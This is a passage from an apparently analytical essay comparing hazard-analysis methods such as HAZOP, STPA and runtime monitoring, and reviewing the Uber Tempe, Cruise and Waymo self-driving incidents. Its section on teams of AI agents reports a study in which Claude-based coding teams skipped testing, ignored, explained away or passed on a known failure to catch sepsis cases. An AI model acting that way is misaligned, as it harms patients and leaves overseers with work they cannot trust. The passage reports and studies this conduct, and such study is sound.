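In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat analysed the same kind of quarry with two of the older methods. They applied HAZOP's guide words to messages between machines as well as to sensors and other parts. For messages, "more" can mean that a message reaches too many machines or arrives twice, and "reverse" means that the sender and receiver are swapped.

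One hazard found with the guide word "other than" is that a mission could go to the wrong hauler. The message is valid and the hauler carries out the mission correctly, but it may drive into an area where people are working. An FMEA of that hauler would have no failure to list, because the hazard exists only in relation to the rest of the site.

The paper's remedy is less convincing. The paper lists a wrong command from a person as one cause, but recommends an efficient networking protocol, which would deliver the wrong mission more reliably instead of preventing it. A better remedy would be for the server to check each mission against a list of areas where people are present.

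They then drew fault trees for injuries, damage and failed missions, and put wrong missions under "communication failure". They judged communication failure to be the most vulnerable event but gave no probabilities. They also treated communication failures and emergent interactions as much the same, so their analysis is about designed interactions. The analysis does show that HAZOP teams can find hazards between machines if they treat the messages as part of the system.

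*SUCCESS* (2020), Mälardalen University's final report on the wider quarry project, describes a hazard that involves no wrong message. Haulers arriving at a loading or charging zone from different directions may collide even though each has a collision-avoidance system. Suppose a hauler travels at 5 metres per second, brakes at 1 metre per second squared, and can detect obstacles 20 metres away. It needs 12.5 metres to stop, so it will pass any test with a parked machine. But two such haulers approaching head-on need a total of 25 metres to stop, so each will still be moving at 2.2 metres per second when they collide. The project addresses this hazard by letting only one machine at a time into places such as the loading point.

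The report also explains that engineers might miss such hazards because existing standards concentrate on single machines and because analysts can rate a hazard as less critical if an operator could press the emergency button. On this site, a rescue team coming to help an injured worker would be in danger unless someone had first switched off the haulers.

Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, critics of STPA, later proposed a broader method in *A Structured Safety Analysis Process for Systems-of-Systems (SafeSoS)* (2022). Engineers describe the system of systems on three levels, then look for emergent hazards with fault trees, FMEA, HAZOP and two other techniques. The process keeps the older methods and mainly changes the description that analysts start from. That change may well provide most of the benefit, but the researchers demonstrated the process on their own industrial case, so it is unclear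 whether other teams would find more hazards with it.

### STPA for teams

STPA's developers accept part of the criticism. In their slides *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023) write that STPA "needs more guidance to systematically handle collaborative interactions". The two sides therefore disagree less about designed interactions than it first appears.

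STPA-Teaming extends STPA by adding nine features of teamwork to the control structure. Several describe how controllers share, hand over or redistribute authority as they work. Others cover changes in who ranks above whom, who belongs to the team and who can communicate with whom. The remaining three are coordination between equals, agreement between the controllers' process models, and controllers completing each other's control loops.

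Analysts then look for unsafe combinations of control actions. With two controllers and two possible actions, each controller may give or not give each action, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. A further eight cases concern timing, such as one controller ending an action before the other starts. In the quarry, both fleet control and the remote operator can command the hauler to brake. In one combination neither gives the command, perhaps because each has the other recorded as in charge. If fleet control gives up the hauler before the operator has taken over, nobody can brake it in the interval.

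Analysing combinations of commands answers the objection that STPA considers commands one at a time, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight controllers with two actions each have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations. Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* presents an algorithm that groups similar combinations and automates part of the search for gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches in authority.

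Kopeikin tried STPA-Teaming on crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, and found hazard causes that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, although a second analysis of any system, by any method, would probably find something new. Bishop applied STPA-Teaming to laser links between aircraft, which depend on precise pointing and close coordination in flight. Outside MIT, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues used a related extension, STPA-Coordination, for a drone certification programme (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026).

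Engineers may need such methods more in the future. Kopeikin and colleagues classified 101 interactions described in the aerospace literature, and the ones in systems not yet in service tended to have more of the nine features. They warn that the sample does not represent all systems.

### Collective behaviour that nobody designed

In the line of ten cars, each brakes harder than the one in front. If the first brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the braking increases by 5% with each car, the tenth has to brake at 5 × 1.05⁹, or about 7.8 metres per second squared. That is just below 8, the maximum its brakes can produce. An eleventh car would need 8.1 and could not stop in time.

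An analyst who examined any two neighbouring cars would see only a small difference. STPA-Teaming would not help much either, because its combinations record whether and when each controller acts, and here every car brakes when it should. The danger comes from multiplying ten small differences, so engineers have to calculate or simulate the combined effect. However, Ul Muram and colleagues point out that simulation can produce thousands or millions of logs, each with tens of thousands of entries, which a human analyst can hardly read.

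Kaloudi and Li asked whether existing methods could identify risks from emergent behaviour in a swarm of drones. In their scenario, an attacker feeds false data to several sensors. The drones then miscalculate their own state, issue wrong commands and affect the rest of the swarm. Kaloudi and Li considered four methods that cover both accidents and attacks. STPA-SafeSec and FMVEA extend STPA and FMEA to security. Bayesian networks are diagrams of causes linked by conditional probabilities, and the last method is a general risk framework by the risk researcher Terje Aven. They rated these against seven factors that can give rise to new risks:

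| Factor | Strongest methods | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific unknowns | Bayesian networks, Aven's framework | Analysts can express uncertainty |
| Lost safety margins | STPA-SafeSec | It covers complex interactions between components |
| Positive feedback, which amplifies a disturbance | STPA-SafeSec | It includes feedback loops |
| Changes over time | STPA-SafeSec | The other methods use static models |
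| Communication | Aven's framework | Analysts work both from causes to effects and back |
| Unequal information between parts | Bayesian networks and Aven's framework, in part | Analysts can allow for partial information |
| Malicious acts | None fully | Each method leaves out some kinds of threat |

The pattern is plausible, since a method based on feedback loops should be better for studying feedback than one based on a list of components. But Kaloudi and Li assigned the ratings themselves, based on the literature, and left applying the methods to a specific case for future work. The line of cars also shows that an analyst can include a feedback loop in a diagram without working out how strongly it amplifies an error.

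Some of the ratings are based on little evidence. Kaloudi and Li judge that FMVEA cannot be used on learning systems, but the study they cite, by Torkildson and colleagues, examined an autonomous boat with no learned component. Kaloudi and Li also say STPA-SafeSec does not consider parts that might hide information, such as neural-network controllers. Bowers and Thomas did apply ordinary STPA to such a controller by assuming it could do anything, although they examined only one aircraft.

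Kaloudi and Li also limited the study to simpler forms of emergence, which they consider predictable at least in principle. They excluded the strongest form, which in the classification they use includes behaviour that arises between systems of systems, so their ratings can't settle the dispute about the quarry.

### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can now measure how a team's behaviour differs from that of its members by running the same AI model many times, both alone and in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, working either alone or in a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

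The agents could not meet both of their goals. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. To stay within the budget, the program could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases.

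Teams resolved this conflict less safely than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17.

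Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility. Team members were less likely to test the complete program on patient data, and so less likely to discover that it missed sepsis cases. If they did discover it, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to someone else. The researchers tried several remedies, and estimated how much each improved on the ordinary team across all five models:

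| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught (percentage points) | Share explained by testing, discovery and attempted repair |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 13 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Combining the lead with a specification was the most reliable remedy on both software tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole program did not close the gap either.

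The evidence for diffusion of responsibility is good but not conclusive. Another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from the transcripts after being told how each run had ended. It had to quote evidence, but the outcomes may still have influenced its classifications. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The result for the safety lead is more secure because the researchers changed the team and measured what happened.

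### Whether a control diagram would have predicted it

An STPA analyst could have diagrammed this team in a few minutes. The manager divides up the work and can run the finished program but cannot edit it. Each coder can edit files but is responsible for only one module. The analyst would then look for a controller with the responsibility, feedback and authority to enforce the constraint that the program must catch nearly all sepsis cases. No agent has all three, which is the kind of gap in authority that Kopeikin's method is meant to expose. The natural repair is to give all three to one agent, which is the safety lead's role.

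The diagram would have helped much less in predicting the size of the problem, because it is the same for all five models, while the gap on the sepsis task ranged from 1 to 59 points. It could also have made some of the failed remedies look promising, since adding a reviewer adds a feedback loop and making every coder responsible appears to fill the gap in responsibility. An analyst using STPA-Teaming might have noted that overlapping responsibility lets each agent leave a problem to the others, but this would have been one of many scenarios, with no indication of how often it would occur.

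The gap in the diagram is also easy to find after reading the results. A fairer test would give the team designs to analysts who have not seen the results and ask them to rank the designs by safety. Srinivasan and colleagues have released the software they used to run the teams, so other researchers could then check the rankings on new tasks.

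## Analyses of systems that change after release

A hazard analysis describes a system as it was when the analysts finished their work. Ordinary machines change after that, but engineers can predict changes such as brake pad wear and allow for them in the analysis. Autonomous and learning-enabled systems can change less predictably. Some methods, including SACE, cover only the work done before deployment.

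### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example from emergency braking | Assumption that may stop being true |
|---|---|---|
| The system adapts itself in use | The brake controller adjusts its own settings for a wet road | The controller follows the rules that the analysts examined |
| The developer releases a retrained model | A new detector finds more people at night but misses more small children | Test results for the old detector also describe the new one |
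| The surroundings shift | Electric scooters become common, but the training pictures show none | The operating domain and exposure ratings match the roads the car uses |
| People rely on the system differently | Drivers who have seen the brakes work many times watch the road less | A driver will usually catch what the detector misses |

A hazard analysis can go out of date even if the car stays the same, because scooters become popular or drivers relax. A developer knows about a retrained model and can hold it back, but nobody decides to make these other changes. In the earlier fault tree, the rate of "no braking" would triple if drivers came to trust the system and missed 3 in 10 pedestrians instead of 1 in 10. The coding-agent study that used FRAM described a similar gradual weakening of safeguards in normal use.

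### STPA for systems that adapt themselves

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) divides a self-adaptive system into a managed system, which does a job such as heating water, and a managing system, which changes the managed system's settings. Analysts using earlier methods mostly looked for hazards in the managed system and assumed that the managing system would make each change correctly.

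The method keeps all of STPA's steps, but analysts start the control structure from a ready-made diagram of a managing system. In this diagram, a monitor collects data through probes, an analyser works out the options, a planner chooses one, and an executor applies it through effectors. All four share a store of knowledge about the system, its surroundings and its goals, which serves as their process model.

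Analysts then take an extra step and classify each adaptation. Its type determines what else they must consider when they look for unsafe control actions and loss scenarios:

| Type | What the managing system does | Examples of what analysts must consider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing that affects safety | A probe sends so many requests that it slows a critical controller |
| I | Picks from settings that are safe in all conditions | It applies a setting that is not on the list |
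| II | Picks from settings that are each safe only in certain conditions | It has outdated information and picks a setting for the wrong conditions |
| III | Works out new settings while running | It switches to a safe fallback too late, or its goals conflict |

Diemert and Weber applied the method to a simple water heater of their own and two published designs:

| System | Type | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
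|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Wireless sensor network that alerts security staff | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
| Underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

In one scenario, a sensor on the underwater vehicle slows down. The managing system detects this correctly, but its stored model of how vehicle speed affects the sensor's accuracy is wrong, so it chooses too high a speed and the vehicle records inaccurate data. The vehicle's motion controller follows the new settings correctly, so an analyst who examined only the managed system could miss the cause.

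The counts are a poor measure of how many dangers the method can find, because Diemert and Weber wrote only one or two loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. They limited the number because there are too many possible combinations. They conclude that their preliminary evaluation suggests the method is repeatable and effective, but acknowledge in the same paper that they formally assessed neither. The examples do show that analysts can apply the method to quite different designs.

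The method also requires a managing system with the separate parts shown in the diagram. A neural network that keeps adjusting its own weights has no planner to examine and no list of approved settings. It would be closest to type III, where analysts can require a safe fallback but can't list the new behaviours that should trigger it.

The braking detector doesn't adapt itself, but its manufacturer does much of what a managing system does. Qi and colleagues describe machine-learning development as a spiral in which developers use data from a deployed model to train the next one. An analyst could show the manufacturer as the managing system in the diagram and ask, for instance, what would happen if some cars never received an update.

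### Turning the analysis into monitors

Engineers can also check the analysis while the system is running. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) did this for a simulated emergency braking system with radar and a camera. They used STPA to find possible causes of unsafe braking, wrote a constraint to exclude each cause, and turned the constraints into rules that a program can check against the car's data.

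The simulated brake controller sends a status signal when it brakes, so that the speed controller will release the throttle. This arrangement led to three rules:

- If the status signal shows braking, the speed controller must release the throttle.
- If the car is slowing sharply, the status signal must show braking.
- Messages between the controllers must arrive within a set time.

The researchers then injected two faults. In the first, they corrupted the status signal, so the car braked and accelerated at the same time. The gap to the object ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4 metres. A monitor at the brake controller detected the fault well before this happened. The monitors at the speed controller and on the network detected nothing, because the speed controller was responding correctly to a false signal and the network was delivering it on time.

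In the second, a simulated attacker sent extra messages that delayed the distance and speed data. The network monitor detected this first. The brake controller's monitor reacted later, when the car was not slowing even though it had less time before a collision than it needed to stop.

Gautham and colleagues show that it matters where engineers place a monitor. But they took both faults from the same analysis as the monitors' rules, so detection was to be expected. They do not report detection rates or false alarms. The monitors in Boston and colleagues' more recent study failed to reveal the planted errors.

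Monitors can detect only conditions that somebody has specified. If the camera and radar both missed a child, none of the three rules would be broken, and the brake controller would have no object for which to calculate a time to collision.

Engineers need a second source of information to detect such misses. In an ordinary car, the driver can provide it by braking for a person the detector has not reported. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian per 1,000 hours and drivers catch nine in ten of these misses. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven two hours a day, drivers would catch about 54 misses a month. If the detector's miss rate doubled, they would catch about 108 a month, and the manufacturer would notice. A driverless taxi has no driver to provide this signal, so its manufacturer would have to rely on another sensor or on people who review recordings.

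Engineers could monitor other assumptions in the same way, for example by counting encounters with scooters or measuring how quickly drivers respond to warnings. But they would have to write these assumptions down first, and hazard analyses often leave them implicit.

### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulators have tried limiting how a device can change after release. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs new authorisation for a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety. With a predetermined change control plan, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise specified future changes together with the device. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, set out the methods for making and testing them, and assess their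 impact.

Under FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a retrained model fails them and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it must record the result and not release the change. The manufacturer also compares each new version with both the previous one and the original. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each update were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could make the device ten points worse even though each had passed.

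One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original's. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer would need a new submission to advertise that ability, because the plan contains no tests for predictions.

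The FDA also asks manufacturers which high-risk groups of patients they need to test separately, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. Manufacturers should tell users about changes in performance, which could help keep users from relying on the device when they shouldn't. A shift in the incoming data can trigger retraining. However, a plan authorises only changes the manufacturer makes to the device, so it can't prevent changes in hospitals or doctors' habits.

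The FDA has already authorised these plans under all three of its main routes to market, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. In August 2026, the IMDRF, an international group of regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), which limits planned changes to those within the device's original intended use and notes that some jurisdictions may not accept such plans. The same month, FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

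The FDA's examples explain the policy but provide no evidence that devices with plans are safer. The policy also shares a weakness with run-time monitors, because a manufacturer that doesn't think to test a particular group could release a model that has become worse for that group.

### A retrained detector

Suppose the manufacturer of the braking system retrains its detector and tests both versions on the same 10,000 encounters. These figures are illustrative:

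| Type of pedestrian | Encounters | Missed by old detector | Missed by new detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults on foot | 8,000 | 160 (2%) | 80 (1%) |
| People wheeling bicycles | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 30 (3%) |
| Small children | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| All | 10,000 | 270 (2.7%) | 135 (1.35%) |

The new detector misses half as many pedestrians overall but two and a half times as many small children. If the only requirement were an overall miss rate below 3%, it would pass, and nobody would have a reason to reopen the hazard analysis. It would fail a separate 1% limit for children, but the test must include enough children to show this reliably. With 100 children, the old detector would miss about one and the new one two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

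Gautham and colleagues list 15 unsafe control actions for their braking system, which can stand in for the manufacturer's existing analysis. The fault tree is the one from the earlier example:

| Part of the analysis | Reopen it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | No | Hitting a child is as harmful as before |
| Control structure | Only if the detector's inputs or outputs have changed | The same controllers exchange the same signals |
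| Missing, weak, late or too brief braking (four entries) | Yes | Missing a child, or detecting one late, could cause any of these |
| Unnecessary braking (one entry) | Yes | The new detector may report more people who aren't there |
| Wrong status signals and throttle commands (ten entries) | No | They don't depend on which pedestrians the detector recognises |
| Delays in the data | Only if the new network is slower | At 50 km/h, an extra 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres to the distance needed |
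| Fault tree | Yes | The miss rate has changed, and so may the share of misses in common with a backup monitor |

The unsafe control actions mostly stay the same when the system changes, since braking too late is still unsafe, but engineers need to review the scenarios that explain how those actions could occur. The entry for failing to brake when the system "detects an imminent collision" also needs rewording, because it excludes the case where the detector misses a child.

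The time this review takes depends on traceability, meaning recorded links between each part of the system and the entries that depend on it. Suppose each of the 15 unsafe control actions has four loss scenarios and each scenario takes two hours to review. Reviewing all 60 scenarios would take 120 hours. If the records link only 12 of them to the detector, the review takes 24 hours. A manufacturer that releases an update every month would spend 288 hours a year on reviews instead of 1,440, which could determine whether anyone does them at all.

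The links also have to be correct. Gautham and colleagues' table links late braking to the hazard of being too close to an object, but links missing and weak braking only to the hazard of travelling at the wrong speed. The table is a partial illustration, but an engineer who followed the links from the first hazard would overlook the two entries most relevant to an undetected child. Most of the STPA studies that Qi and colleagues surveyed also left out development, so engineers using such an analysis would have nowhere to record that a change in the training images had affected the detection of children.

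The FDA recommends a traceability table too, but its table links each planned change to the methods for making and testing that change. A carmaker using a similar plan would also need to link the test results to the hazards. Otherwise, its engineers could see that the detector had become worse at finding children but not know which parts of the safety analysis were no longer valid.

With a separate limit for children, the manufacturer would hold back the new detector and retrain it with more pictures of children. Meanwhile, its cars would keep missing 10% of people wheeling bicycles, rather than the new detector's 3%. The manufacturer could instead run both detectors and brake if either detected a person. This would reduce the misses but probably cause more unnecessary braking. Engineers would also have to re-examine the control structure, because the second detector is an added component.

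## What accident investigations show about missed hazards

Analysts listed most of the hazards described so far, and some may never hurt anyone. An accident shows that a hazard was real, and investigators usually record what the machine did and what its designers expected people to do. Two crashes involving self-driving cars are especially well documented.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an employee in the driver's seat supervised it. Streetlights lit the road. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence:

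| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software registered | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle outside the car's path | Kept going |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown, stationary object | Kept going |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | A vehicle, then alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | Kept going |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | A stationary bicycle, then one travelling along the next lane | Kept going |
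| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 41 | A bicycle in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39 | | The operator took the wheel |

The car reported no sensor or system failure. Its radar first detected Herzberg about 107 metres away, and the car could have stopped in less than 30 metres. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why it didn't. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the record of the object's past positions. It needed this record to predict Herzberg's path, because it did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it made a new prediction that treated her either as a stationary object or as traffic following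 its lane.

Uber's engineers had also limited emergency braking because they were concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the software waited one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to act, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. After that second, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe.

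When the software registered the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Police tests found that it could slow at about 9 metres per second squared. By a rough calculation that allows 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take effect, full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 20 mph, and the energy of the impact to about a quarter.

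### The operator Uber relied on

Uber counted on the operator to brake in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators as contributing factors.

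The investigators also concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. A fault tree that gives the operator a fixed miss probability can therefore mislead. If engineers halve the software's miss rate, operators may pay less attention, and the combined rate will then fall by less than half.

Uber had removed two other safeguards. About five months before the crash, it went from two employees per car to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during testing, to avoid possible interference between the two sets of radar. Thatcham Research in Britain later re-created the encounter with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

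Uber's test division had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan, but it knew that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks and that operators used their phones. It trained operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them. It had also caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber therefore didn't need a new method to identify these hazards, but it failed to turn them into adequate requirements for the software and for supervising operators.

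Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, looked for the reasons behind this in 48 documents, including investigation files, Uber's safety reviews and press reports. He classed the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or failed to learn) and cultural. One structural pattern is "vigilance dependencies", in which safety depends on someone paying constant attention. He also found that Uber could put new software on public roads without the software first passing a defined set of track tests, and that staff who had safety concerns could not halt testing.

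Macrae cites press reports that managers set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and that engineers removed some emergency braking a few days later. If these reports are right, the one-second delay partly reflects a management target. An STPA analyst could include those managers as controllers, while an FMEA of the car's components would leave them out. Macrae calls his framework provisional because he built it from one crash and some of the reporting is contested. Since its categories came from this crash, the crash can't be used to test whether an analyst using them beforehand would have found the danger.

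### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

The report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator has two parts, an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined their timelines:

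| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −4.7 | 15 | The woman stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The other car hits her |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, at the last moment when braking could have avoided her |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The taxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | 18.6 | The taxi hits her, and then runs over her |
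| 1.78 | 0 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | | The taxi starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 8.8 | 0 | The taxi stops again, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, but Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* uses the same analysis to attribute the dragging to "a series of technical failures". The taxi did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged its own position. Both descriptions are reasonable because no part had failed but the design had a functional insufficiency in SOTIF's sense.

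The taxi's sensors picked up signs that something was wrong. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and one wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software eventually responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop, but it did not recognise that a person was underneath.

Pulling over was itself a safety measure, meant to reach what developers call a "minimal risk condition", in which a vehicle that has had a problem comes to a stable stop, preferably out of traffic. Pulling over addresses the danger of obstruction that SACE's decision table lists for stopping, but it is safe only if the space under and around the car is clear.

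### Nobody had time to step in

No one on board the taxi could intervene, and remote staff in Arizona were not supervising it continuously. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again. A control diagram could therefore have shown a person able to help, even though that person had no chance to act. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any detected collision, even if it blocks traffic.

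Koopman's follow-up article, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), argues that a safety driver in the vehicle could also have prevented the dragging. The Tempe crash supports this argument, although it gives reason to doubt safety drivers in general. A driver who had missed everything before the collision would still have felt it, and even the distracted operator in Tempe braked 0.7 seconds after impact. The Cruise taxi did not start to pull over until 1.83 seconds after its impact.

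Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking. Koopman criticises the first comparison because Exponent also found that the taxi itself had time to brake. The second comparison is more useful for hazard analysis because it identifies a task that every driver does without instruction and that nobody had successfully automated in the taxi.

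Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". It would be hard to predict that one car would throw a person in front of another, but an analyst who began with the hazard "the taxi moves while a person is underneath it" would not have needed to. Someone could also end up under the taxi after falling off a bicycle. This supports STPA's practice of working backwards from hazards.

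Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Cruise said that a car that hit a pedestrian low on the ground could try to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Cruise also said that a taxi with the new software would have remained stationary in the October crash. The new software corrects one unsafe command, but it doesn't show whether engineers had reviewed the car's other automatic responses to a collision.

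### Stopped school buses, 2025

More recent cases involve school buses. American drivers must stop and wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 the federal regulator opened an investigation into Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars stopping beside such a bus and then driving around it while children were getting off. That December, Waymo filed a software recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses, and reported that several happened after Waymo had updated the software.

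In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) use pop-up stop signs near school buses as an example of something a car must detect for itself, because its stored map may be out of date. They calculate that a car travelling at 30 mph with a one-second reaction time needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. Engineers could use those distances to set a requirement for detecting the sign.

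Better detection might not have prevented the Atlanta case, however, because the car had already stopped, and the dangerous decision was to set off again. One type of unsafe control action in STPA is a command that ends too soon, and an analyst could have applied it to "stay stopped" with almost no knowledge of the car's perception. The Austin reports also suggest that an update meant to correct a known hazard may not remove it.

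### Why every method seems to work afterwards

With the investigations in hand, it is easy to find a step in each method that could have revealed the two crash scenarios:

| Method | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | The tracking function loses an object's history | The collision detector reports the wrong point of impact |
| Fault tree | The software brakes too late AND the operator is not watching | The taxi moves AND a person is underneath |
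| HAZOP | "Late" applied to braking | "Other than" applied to the point of impact |
| STPA | The brake command comes too late for a person in the path | The taxi pulls over while a person is underneath |
| SACE | A person is present, but the car registers something else | A person is present but not registered when the taxi decides whether to move |

Every cell in the table has an entry because the answers were already known. A team working in 2017 would have had thousands of other possibilities to consider and no reason to prefer this one. HARA could rate the severity of either hazard, but identifying the causes would still require another method.

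The table suggests a modest advantage for STPA and SACE, because their analysts have to consider whether the pull-over manoeuvre could be dangerous in some situation. An FMEA team might have listed it as the remedy for other failures and never examined it. But this advantage is inferred from how the methods work, and neither crash provides evidence that a team using STPA or SACE would have found the problem.

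Molloy and McDermid's guide word "intermittent" fits the changing classifications in Tempe perfectly, but the crash can't test a method that came after it.

The result also depends on how closely a listed scenario has to match the accident. Almost any hazard analysis of a car would include "collision with a pedestrian", which describes both crashes, but hardly any would include a woman thrown from one car into the path of another. A more useful scenario is "the car moves after a collision without establishing where nearby people are", which is specific enough to suggest a requirement but general enough that someone could have written it before the accident.

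### What the public record leaves out

The most important document is usually missing. Neither Uber nor Cruise appears to have published the hazard analysis it was using before its crash, if it had one. Without it, there are at least four possible explanations for an accident:

- Nobody analysed that part of the system.
- Analysts examined it and overlooked the scenario.
- They found the scenario but judged it too unlikely to matter.
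- They recommended a measure that the company didn't carry out.

Only the second is clearly a weakness in the method or its users. The third could be a problem with how the method ranks risks, and the fourth is a failure of management. For Tempe, the evidence points mostly to management, since Uber knew that people crossed the road there and that operators used their phones. For San Francisco, outsiders can't tell, because Quinn Emanuel excluded the safety processes behind Cruise's vehicles from its review.

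That report is also limited by its source. Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors (Smith, 2024), and the law firm did not interview the regulators who had accused Cruise of withholding information. Koopman advises readers to assume that both parts of the report present Cruise as favourably as possible. The Tempe record is stronger because an independent agency wrote it, although much of the technical data came from Uber.

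Voluntary disclosure has not provided enough information about hazards. The federal regulator invited companies to submit safety self-assessments, but only 16 had done so when the NTSB finished its Tempe report in 2019, while 62 had permits to test in California. The assessments varied widely in detail, and the regulator published no evaluation of them. Uber submitted its own in November 2018, almost eight months after the crash. The NTSB recommended that submission be mandatory and that the regulator evaluate the assessments. Those changes would help, but the assessments summarize a company's approach to safety, which is much less informative than its list of hazards.

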